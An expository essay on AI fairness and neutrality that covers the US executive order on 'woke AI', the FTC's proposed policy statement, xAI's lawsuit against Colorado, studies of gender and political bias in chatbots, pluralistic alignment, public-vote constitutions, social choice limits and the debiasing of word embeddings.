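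The argument assumes that a system should report the world accurately, including facts that people dislike, and treat individuals alike whatever group they belong to. Suppose seven in ten sales managers are men. If a developer tunes a chatbot to tell recruiters that about half are women, the chatbot's answer is wrong. If the chatbot then adds points to CVs with female names, it treats men worse because of their sex, which is disparate treatment even if the motive is good. Nobody chose the skew that a model picked up from the web, whereas a correction reflects the values of a few employees at a few companies, and users usually can't see that a correction has been made.

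The two rules can conflict. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of college references, a program predicts more accurately if it reads the same reference differently for Black and white pupils. Anyone who holds both rules has to say which one takes priority in such a case.

### The order on "woke AI"

The main official statement of this view is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order says developers have made their models less accurate by building social agendas into them, and it describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive of these agendas. Its definition of DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output, discriminating by race or sex, and building in concepts such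 as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

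The order is narrower than its title suggests because it covers only what the government buys. It also includes a statement that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A vendor may keep its own judgments and still meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompts, specifications or evaluations. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

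On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-26-04 to implement the order. The office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to collect documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies from vendors. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures.

The order's definition of DEI includes both the distortion of facts about race and the concept of unconscious bias. Distorting those facts breaks the accuracy rule by anyone's standard. But whether employers act on unconscious bias is partly a factual question, and there is evidence on it, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with invented CVs. A model that avoided the subject so as not to seem ideological would fail the order's own requirement of truthfulness.

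### The proposal to treat hidden corrections as deception

A second order, also dated December 11, 2025, targeted state laws. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that the order named Colorado's AI law and included the claim that it "may even force AI models to produce false results". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

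The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency proposed in July. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The FTC reasons that people expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company deceives them if it secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal. The statement's example is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in a factual answer. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the statement does not target ordinary mistakes. Another firm, Steptoe, points out that the theory would also cover a company that changed its outputs to comply with a state law.

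In its announcement, the FTC (2026) applied this argument to Colorado, writing that the state's law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological aims. The agency argues that federal law overrides state law where they conflict. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and comments closed on July 31, 2026. Even if finalized, the proposal would be guidance, not a binding rule.

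The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would become the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, violating the First Amendment's protection of speech. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the agency misunderstands both how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means. ZwillGen's argument has some merit, because a language model becomes a useful assistant only when its developer steers it in post-training. There is therefore no unsteered chatbot whose answers could serve as the accurate baseline.

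The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Both sides are right about some cases. Mullainathan's correction made the health program fairer and better at finding sick people, but forcing demographic parity on the job-matching website led to more errors. A correction improves accuracy when the original measure was faulty and reduces it when the measure was sound but somebody wants different results.

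### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general over a 2024 state law that required developers to guard against discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) warns that whoever controls the dominant models can quietly change what counts as truth. The company says Grok answers "to only evidence and reason" and accuses Colorado of forcing it to promote the state's views on racial justice.

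xAI's best argument concerns an exemption in Colorado's law, which defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact but excluded measures meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that Colorado bans only the discrimination it dislikes, so developers must adopt the state's opinions to tell which kind is banned. The company claims that the law therefore compels speech and denies people equal protection.

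The exemption does treat the two directions differently, but it is narrower than the complaint implies. It permits, but does not require, systems that expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, for example by advertising a job to more women, which is quite different from marking down men's CVs.

Another part of xAI's case is hard to reconcile with its claim to be neutral. The company argues that the First Amendment protects its choices of training data, system prompts and guardrails because they are editorial judgments that, in PPC Land's summary, reflect its "philosophy and hierarchy of values". If so, Grok already reflects xAI's values before any correction, and Colorado would be replacing one set of values with another.

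The Justice Department has since joined the suit with its own claim that the law violated equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). xAI and the state then agreed to a pause, which the judge granted on April 27, according to Gibson's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. On May 14 Colorado repealed and replaced the law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the suit as still under way in October, so xAI has helped to delay a law but has not yet won the constitutional argument.

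### Corrections that overshot

The best-known example is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot, asked for pictures of historical people, produced Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War and a racially mixed group of American Founding Fathers. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. A varied set of faces is a reasonable response to a request for football players, but not to one for the men who signed the Declaration of Independence. The system is no longer in use, but the order on "woke AI" cites the case.

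In *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024), Raluca Alexandra Fulgu and Valerio Capraro tested GPT-4 for one-sided moral judgments by asking whether it would be acceptable to abuse a person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The model rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. The difference did not appear when they asked about torture, which is worse than abuse but plays a smaller part in debates about the sexes, or when they asked the model to rank moral violations. This pattern suggests the model had learned to react to a sensitive topic rather than to apply a principle about harm. However, GPT-4 is now obsolete, and few people ask chatbots about such scenarios.

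The hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, in which realistic prompts led models to favour Black and female applicants, are closer to ordinary use. So is the test of relationship advice in *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models write stories of misconduct with placeholders for the people, had other models discard any that hinted at a character's sex, and turned the rest into first-person requests for advice. In one, the narrator runs a small apiary with a partner, spends the money meant for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether that was reasonable. The request has two versions, one that begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and one that begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

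The team tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,298 such pairs. Another model then scored each reply, for instance by counting punitive words and recording whether it blamed only the narrator. The table gives the average difference between the two versions. In the stories about public conflicts, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work, only the narrator's sex is stated.

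| What the reply contained | Conflicts between partners | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
| Sympathetic or explanatory words | 1.3 more for women | 0.9 more for women |
| Share of the reply spent correcting the narrator | 14 points more for men | 9 points more for men |
| Full blame on the narrator | 23 points more for men | 6 points more for men |
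| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher for men |

All ten models blamed men more in both kinds of conflict. The scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the models tested, so it might have shared the bias. But when GPT-5.4 did the scoring, the direction was the same in 97.5% of the comparisons. Three people who read 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's sex also mostly agreed with the scores.

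The cause of the gap is less clear. The models might be harsh to men or lenient to women, and the study can't distinguish these because it has no version in which the narrator's sex is unknown. The victim's sex might also matter. In the partner stories, the wrongdoer and the victim are always of opposite sexes, so a model that judged wrongs against women more harshly would produce the same gap. The blame gap is about three quarters smaller in the stories that don't state the victim's sex, which fits this explanation, although the two sets of stories also differ in other ways. The victim's sex can't account for the remaining gap.

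Even if men are more dangerous to their partners, as a defender of the models might say, that can't be the main reason for the gap in full blame either. Of the five kinds of partner conflict, stories of minor violence had the smallest gap, at 19 points, while stories of invasions of privacy had a gap of 26 points.

The study also does not show that debiasing caused the asymmetry. Si and colleagues compared versions of a small Qwen model and found that post-training often made the wording towards men more punitive. But post-training teaches a model many things besides avoiding bias, and people who write about relationships online may already judge men more harshly. The results are good evidence that a bias against men exists in heavily corrected models, but weaker evidence of where it came from.

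### Measuring political slant

If corrections can add a slant, developers need a way to detect one. OpenAI published its method in October 2025 in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics and worded each topic's questions in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A language model then scored the chatbot's answers for five faults: stating a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, refusing without good reason, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and amplifying that viewpoint.

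OpenAI found that its models were nearly objective on neutral questions and most biased on charged ones, especially those with liberal wording. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real replies showed any sign of political bias. The estimate covers all ChatGPT traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles a political argument.

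Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness pairs requests for opposing sides of an issue, such as an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and, in a separate conversation, one against them. A model fails if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and only a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and graded the responses with its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most leading models did well on even-handedness but far worse on a separate measure of how often a reply acknowledged opposing arguments. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28%.

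These tests measure symmetry, not accuracy. If one side of a dispute has better evidence, a model that gives both sides equal care can score 100% and still mislead people. Someone also has to choose the topics and decide which positions are opposites, and Anthropic and OpenAI both built their tests largely around American politics. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest even-handedness score in Fortune's report, put full blame on 88% of the men and 67% of the women in the partner conflicts that Si and colleagues studied.

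In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that no test could certify complete neutrality. People disagree about what counts as neutral, and biases enter through the training data, the design of the algorithms and the way users interact with a model. Complete neutrality may not always be desirable either, since few people would want a chatbot to stay neutral about slavery.

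But Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. A model can refuse a political question, avoid the contested part of it, set out several reasonable views, or answer and state that its answer takes a side. A developer can hold the model to the same standard for all users, let it reflect each user's outlook, or publish how it works. A society can also rely on many different models instead of one neutral one.

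Each option has a drawback. A model that refuses to answer doesn't help a voter who wants to understand a ballot measure, and one that reflects users' opinions will confirm their mistakes. Setting out the reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. The order on "woke AI" has the same problem, since its drafters had to decide that systemic racism was an ideological idea before they could ask models to be neutral about it. The order's disclosure provision is easier to defend, because it matches one of Fisher and colleagues' approximations and doesn't require anyone to find the exact centre.

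### Describing the world and deciding what to do

Many arguments over neutrality become easier when it is clear whether the user wants a description or a decision. A user who asks who usually gets a job is asking a question of fact, and the answer may mention race or sex, while a user who asks who should get the job is asking how to treat particular people.

Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has focused on treating groups identically and has neglected cases where a model should differentiate between them. The US military draft, for example, applies only to men. A model that gives both sexes the same answer about their duty to register is wrong, and a young man who believed it could break the law. Other cases depend on values. Wang and colleagues suggest that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling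 girls terrorists, because only the first repeats a damaging stereotype.

They wrote about 16,000 questions across eight such settings and tested ten models. Some models that did almost perfectly on standard bias tests did much worse on these questions. Telling models to avoid bias could also make them do worse, because they then ignored differences that mattered. Google's image generator had failed in the same way, by applying a rule about fair representation to a question of historical fact.

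Wang and colleagues used separate questions for facts and for values. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) put the same case to a model both ways. They wrote 697 scenarios in six areas, including hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each describes two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically advantaged group and one from a disadvantaged group.

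In one scenario, two candidates who differ only in race compete for one interview for a field service technician job. When the researchers asked who was *likely* to get it, Claude Opus 4.6 named the advantaged candidate and cited documented discrimination. When they asked who *should* get it and told the model to choose one, it chose the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal both times, so it declined to choose.

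The researchers score each model by subtraction:

separation = share of equal verdicts when deciding − share of equal verdicts when predicting

A model scores +1 if it always treats equals alike in its own decisions but always predicts that others won't, and about 0 if it gives the same kind of answer to both questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 +0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, or +0.02 when the researchers removed the instruction to choose one person.

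A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since GPT-5.5 may have been sensibly cautious about predicting a single employer's choice, and the researchers did not check whether any prediction was true. The scores depend heavily on wording. Removing one word, such as "should" or "likely", from a simplified prompt moved some averages by as much as 0.46. A Claude model wrote all the scenarios, which might have helped the two Claude models, although a judge from OpenAI agreed with 99% of the verdicts.

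The models also did worse in hiring than the averages suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an equal verdict in only 15% of its hiring decisions, because the prompt told it to pick someone. When the candidates had no relevant differences, all six models tended to pick the one listed first in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the first candidate measured 0.80 on a scale where 1 means always favouring the same side. When the researchers averaged over both orders, Sonnet 4.6 favoured the disadvantaged candidate by 0.11, and the other five models leaned the same way.

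A recruiter can remove the larger of these effects by running each comparison twice, with the names in opposite orders. People disagree about the smaller one, which is discrimination against the advantaged candidate under the rule that individuals should be treated alike. Bhargava and colleagues also take equal treatment as their standard, but they acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may think a tie should go to the person whose group has had fewer chances.

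## The view that fairness must answer to many sets of values

People can agree on all the facts about two equal candidates and still disagree about which one should get a job, so better data won't settle the argument. A chatbot that serves both sides will seem biased to somebody whichever rule it follows. Some researchers conclude that no developer can define "unbiased" alone. They propose pluralistic alignment, designing AI to respect several sets of human values instead of one.

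### Reasonable disagreement

The argument draws on the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) wrote that people in a free society normally arrive at conflicting religious, philosophical and moral views, which he called the "fact of reasonable pluralism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, philosophers in this tradition believe that such disagreement doesn't come only from prejudice, selfishness or bad reasoning. The questions are hard, and the encyclopedia's *John Rawls* adds that conscientious people answer them differently because their upbringing, class and work differ. Rawls concluded that citizens should settle basic political questions only on terms they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal people.

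Rawls was writing about states, not companies, and applied the idea to judges, officials and candidates for office. He explicitly exempted the media. Users can also switch chatbots more easily than citizens can leave a society. The argument is therefore strongest where people can't switch, as when one model screens applicants for many employers.

Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, argues that researchers use "fairness" as a placeholder for several competing ideas about equality. Formal measures of fairness usually conflict, so somebody has to choose between those ideas before an engineer can correct a system.

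People who believe in equality would give the recruiter different advice about the rule against employment gaps. Luck egalitarians want society to correct inequalities that come from bad luck, but not those that come from people's own choices. On a simple version of this view, an applicant who chose to stay at home with a child has no complaint about the rule. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that the view abandons people who give up wages to care for others.

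The right measure of fairness may also depend on the setting. Most people accept a test for a job but not for the right to vote. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may be enough in hiring. At an airport, a government might want to search the same share of every group even if the risks differ, because singling out one group damages social solidarity.

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Some think it is wrong because of the decision-maker's hostility or disrespect. On this view, a chatbot can't discriminate, because it has neither, though the people who build or deploy it can. Others object to judging individuals by generalisations about a group, as when an employer rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average. But aptitude tests also rely on generalisations about how people with a given score usually perform, so this objection would rule out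 nearly every method of selection.

Technology experts were already worried about the lack of agreement before chatbots became popular. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked them whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good" by 2030. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reported that 68% of the 602 respondents said no. Many expected profit and social control to come first, and many doubted that people could agree on what ethical AI was. Pew had emailed more than 10,000 people and counted whoever chose to reply, and 77% of those who gave a location were in North America, so the result doesn't show what experts in general believed.

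*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies Rawls's argument to AI. Even a developer who had found the true theory of morality couldn't prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, recommends looking for principles that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons.

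Gabriel argues against letting every country choose its own principles, because some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies also come into conflict over values, and a global technology is hard to divide into national versions. But worldwide agreement may be shallower than it looks. A 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on words such as "justice and fairness", though people who use those words may still disagree about whether fairness concerns only how a system decides or also who ends up better off. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

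### Three designs and one contested question

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways to make a model pluralistic. For example, a user might ask each kind of model whether universities should consider race in admissions.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Such a model would first state the fact that the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. On whether universities *should* consider race, it would explain that some people see it as a remedy for past and present exclusion, others see it as unfair to individuals, and others would rather give weight to family income.

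Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large numbers of people agree with it. Someone has to decide how many people are enough. If the threshold is too low, the model will present fringe claims as one side of a balanced debate. Reporting how much support each answer has could reduce this problem, but Sorensen and colleagues note that models struggled to do so.

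A *steerable* model adopts a viewpoint that somebody has chosen. If the user asks for the view of someone who thinks institutions should never classify people by race, the model generates arguments against considering race. If the user asks for the view of someone who thinks universities owe redress for past exclusion, it generates arguments for considering race. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* puts personalisation in this category, since a personalised model reflects the values of one user. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints the model may not adopt. A model prompted to answer as a Black American may also produce a caricature by reducing the views of millions of people to one.

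A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 50% of a country's adults oppose considering race, 30% support it and 20% are unsure, then a model asked the question 1,000 times should give about 500 answers opposing it, 300 supporting it and 200 that are unsure. This is useful for trying out a survey before paying for a real one, but much less useful to a student who asks once and gets a view picked by chance. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and its developer would have to choose the population.

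Sorensen and colleagues tested whether post-training makes models worse at matching the spread of opinion in a population. They gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and measured the distance between the models' answers and those of each country's public. A distance of 0 means the two sets of answers have the same spread. For comparison, the distance between the Japanese and US publics was 0.26.

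| Model | US public, before post-training | US public, after | Japanese public, before | Japanese public, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

After post-training, the Llama and Gemma models' answers were about twice as far from the American public's as the Japanese public's answers were. This doesn't mean that the models held foreign opinions, because post-training tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few options, whereas a public's answers are spread across many. Even a model that always gave the most popular answer would score badly. The models are old, and the test doesn't measure how well they can explain several views in one reply.

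The designs work better for answering questions than for making decisions. A chatbot can describe three views of university admissions, but a recruiter with one vacancy can't follow three different views of whom to hire. A distributional model would be even worse for hiring, because it might apply one rule to Tamika's CV and another to Todd's. Steering gives every applicant the same rule, but the employer chooses the rule by which applicants are judged.

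### Asking people around the world

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early attempt to record differing values. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 the participants described their backgrounds and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In two thirds of the conversations, the researchers asked participants to raise a topic that mattered to them or that people in their community disagreed about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

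Nearly everyone wanted models to be factual, but they differed widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100. People therefore disagree even about whether pluralistic alignment is important.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. This is partly because different groups talked about different things, but people also disagreed when they asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and they didn't all like the same answers.

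No model was the favourite of a majority of participants. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25% if participants had picked at random, so there was some agreement. The figure reflects people's preference for longer answers and dislike of refusals as well as their values. Although the sample was unusually broad, it consisted of English-speaking online workers and leaned white, Western and educated.

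In a 2025 project, researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Raters can't show that they would prefer something else if every answer leans the same way, so the team prompted models to produce deliberately different answers. They published almost 200,000 comparisons as a dataset called Community Alignment.

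OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes the behaviour it wants. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes, but the company itself decided which ones to adopt.

Research in 2026 has turned to building the designs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give the range of reasonable answers, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines models that adapt to the values of different organisations. In one area it tested, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how faithfully they followed the organisation's way of deciding. An employer that checks only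 whether a chatbot reaches the expected decisions might therefore not notice that it applies the wrong values.

### Writing a chatbot's rules by public vote

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the rules for a chatbot. They used Anthropic's post-training method, in which a model learns from a constitution, a written list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

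The team recruited 1,002 US adults who had already heard of generative AI, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on rules that others had proposed and could then add their own. They proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that a constitution couldn't implement, which left 275 rules.

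A simple majority vote would have let a large group override a small one. Instead, the researchers used software to sort participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then scored each rule by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group support a rule. About three quarters of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest score of any rule included in the constitution was 0.723, so this rule would be left out. Most real proposals were less divisive, with a median score of 0.70.

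The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version scored lower for bias on all nine social dimensions of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and the two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge.

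That result shows that public input need not make a model worse or more biased, but the voting may not have caused the improvement, since a developer could have written the same rules about impartiality without asking anyone. The public's model was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People may want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their views.

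The participants agreed partly because the rules were general. Under one rule, the model should choose the response that is "most fair and impartial". Supporters and opponents of race-conscious admissions could both vote for that rule and expect opposite results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

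### Majorities and the people they outvote

People who suffer discrimination are often a minority, so a process that follows the majority may fail the people who most need protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the vote on the chatbot's constitution as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair, because a rule needed broad support in both groups of voters. But voters were grouped by similar opinions, not by race, religion or disability.

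Suppose a minority makes up 10% of each opinion group, and all its members oppose a rule that everyone else supports. Agreement is 90% in both groups, so the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the rule easily passes. The method protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough questions for the software to put them in their own group. Nobody can tell whether this happened with racial minorities, because the recruiting company's tools couldn't balance the sample by race and the researchers chose not to analyse votes by demographic group.

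Kirk and colleagues found direct evidence of the problem when they repeatedly drew panels of 100 people from their US sample, let each panel pick its favourite model, and checked how much other participants liked it. All-white panels appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer that looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panels.

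One remedy is to combine people's ratings in a way that gives more weight to those who are badly served. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this:

w = ((1/n) × the sum of r^(1 − α) over all raters)^(1/(1 − α))

Here n is the number of raters and r is one person's rating. The number α, which is zero or more, sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean takes its place. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

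Suppose ten people rate two possible replies. Eight give reply A a 9 and reply B a 7. The other two, who belong to the group the replies describe, give A a 1 and B a 6.

| How the ratings are combined | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Lowest rating (α without limit) | 1 | 6 |

The reply that two people find insulting scores highest on average, but the other methods rank the reply that everyone can tolerate above it. However, a formula based on the lowest rating would let one bigot veto a reply that treats a minority decently. Choosing α is therefore a decision about fairness that somebody has to make before counting the ratings.

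### When adapting to the user serves prejudice

A steerable model removes the need for a vote, but it can adapt to bad values as readily as good ones. An employer who thinks mothers make unreliable managers could write that view into the system prompt, where applicants would never see it. The model would then discriminate against mothers because it followed the employer's values. Kirk and colleagues warn more generally that one person's preferences may conflict with other people's interests.

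This objection is strongest when the person steering the model doesn't bear the consequences. A user who wants marriage advice from a Catholic or a secular point of view is mainly choosing for themselves, while a recruiter is choosing for the applicants. A developer could reasonably allow wide variation in the first case and very little in the second. Some conversations fall in between. If a user keeps asking for confirmation that a religious group can't be trusted, nobody loses a job, but the user may later treat members of the group worse.

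### The limits of adding up rankings

Even when everyone's views are decent, there may be no consistent way to combine them. Social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into a joint decision, has known this since the eighteenth century. Suppose three equally large groups rank three admissions policies:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
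| Group 1 | Consider race | Consider income | Grades only |
| Group 2 | Consider income | Grades only | Consider race |
| Group 3 | Grades only | Consider race | Consider income |

Groups 1 and 3 would rather consider race than income. Groups 1 and 2 would rather consider income than use only grades. Groups 2 and 3 would rather use only grades than consider race. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and a chatbot told to follow the majority would have no stable answer. If the vote took place in rounds, whoever set the order could decide the winner.

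In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble with majority voting extends to other voting rules. Suppose people may rank three or more options in any order. Arrow wanted a rule that always produces a consistent group ranking, respects any preference that everyone shares, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator.

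Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so a developer can avoid it by asking people how *strongly* they prefer each option, as Kirk and colleagues did with their sliding scale. But then a score of 60 has to mean the same thing for everyone, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, concludes from these results that no perfect procedure exists, so designing a good one takes judgment. Public input can still be useful despite the theorem, and many real sets of preferences contain no cycle. But the theorem does mean that the people who design the procedure influence the result. Huang and colleagues, for example, kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95.

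### A floor of rights

Pluralists usually answer these objections by proposing a set of basic rights that no vote or user setting can override, while allowing other values to vary. Rawls gave such rights priority over the general good and argued that nobody could reasonably expect others to accept slavery or the denial of the vote to women. Gabriel suggests international human rights as a global version of this set, because people can support them for different reasons and scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

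A floor of rights deals well with the clearest cases. It would stop the employer who distrusts mothers, even if the chatbot could follow that employer's wishes faithfully, and it would stop a majority from voting to exclude a religious minority from jobs. But Gabriel points out that the most widely accepted rights mostly forbid harm, so they give little guidance about what an AI system should aim for. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also developed mainly to govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

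A minimum set of rights does not settle the dispute over university admissions or the tie between two candidates. Nearly everyone would include a right not to be discriminated against, but some people think that considering race violates that right, while others think it can help secure it. Governments disagree too, as the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's 2024 law showed.

The floor isn't neutral either. Rawls accepted that people who reject constitutional democracy would also reject his account of what citizens owe each other. That is a good reason to admit the floor favors some values, but not to remove it, since minorities would then be at the mercy of whoever controls the system. Gabriel thinks voting and public discussion could give such principles legitimacy, but also warns that whole societies have accepted serious injustices. A public vote on the floor could repeat the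 mistakes it is meant to prevent.

In practice, developers now decide much of this themselves. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest sign of it, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. This is close to the structure that pluralists recommend, in which behaviour can vary above a fixed minimum standard, although users can influence only the variation and have no vote on the minimum.

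## Whether debiasing removes bias or hides it

Under any standard of fairness, a model can pass a test either because its bias is gone or because training taught it to avoid the few expressions of bias that testers usually look for. Since 2019, when two researchers re-examined an early method for debiasing word embeddings, researchers have disagreed about whether debiasing removes bias or hides it.

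### Subtracting gender from word embeddings

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a way to reduce gender bias in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Their embedding was built from Google News articles and used 300 numbers per word. They found a gender direction by comparing the numbers for pairs such as "she" and "he", then subtracted it from every word that should not depend on sex. Afterward, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", while "grandmother" kept its gender. Paid raters judged 19% of the analogies produced by the original embedding to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after the subtraction.

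Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined the repaired embedding in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly female before the repair and the 500 that had leaned most strongly male, and had a program split them into two clusters using only their similarity in the repaired embedding. The clusters matched the old leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% in the original embedding, so the repair had barely changed the grouping.

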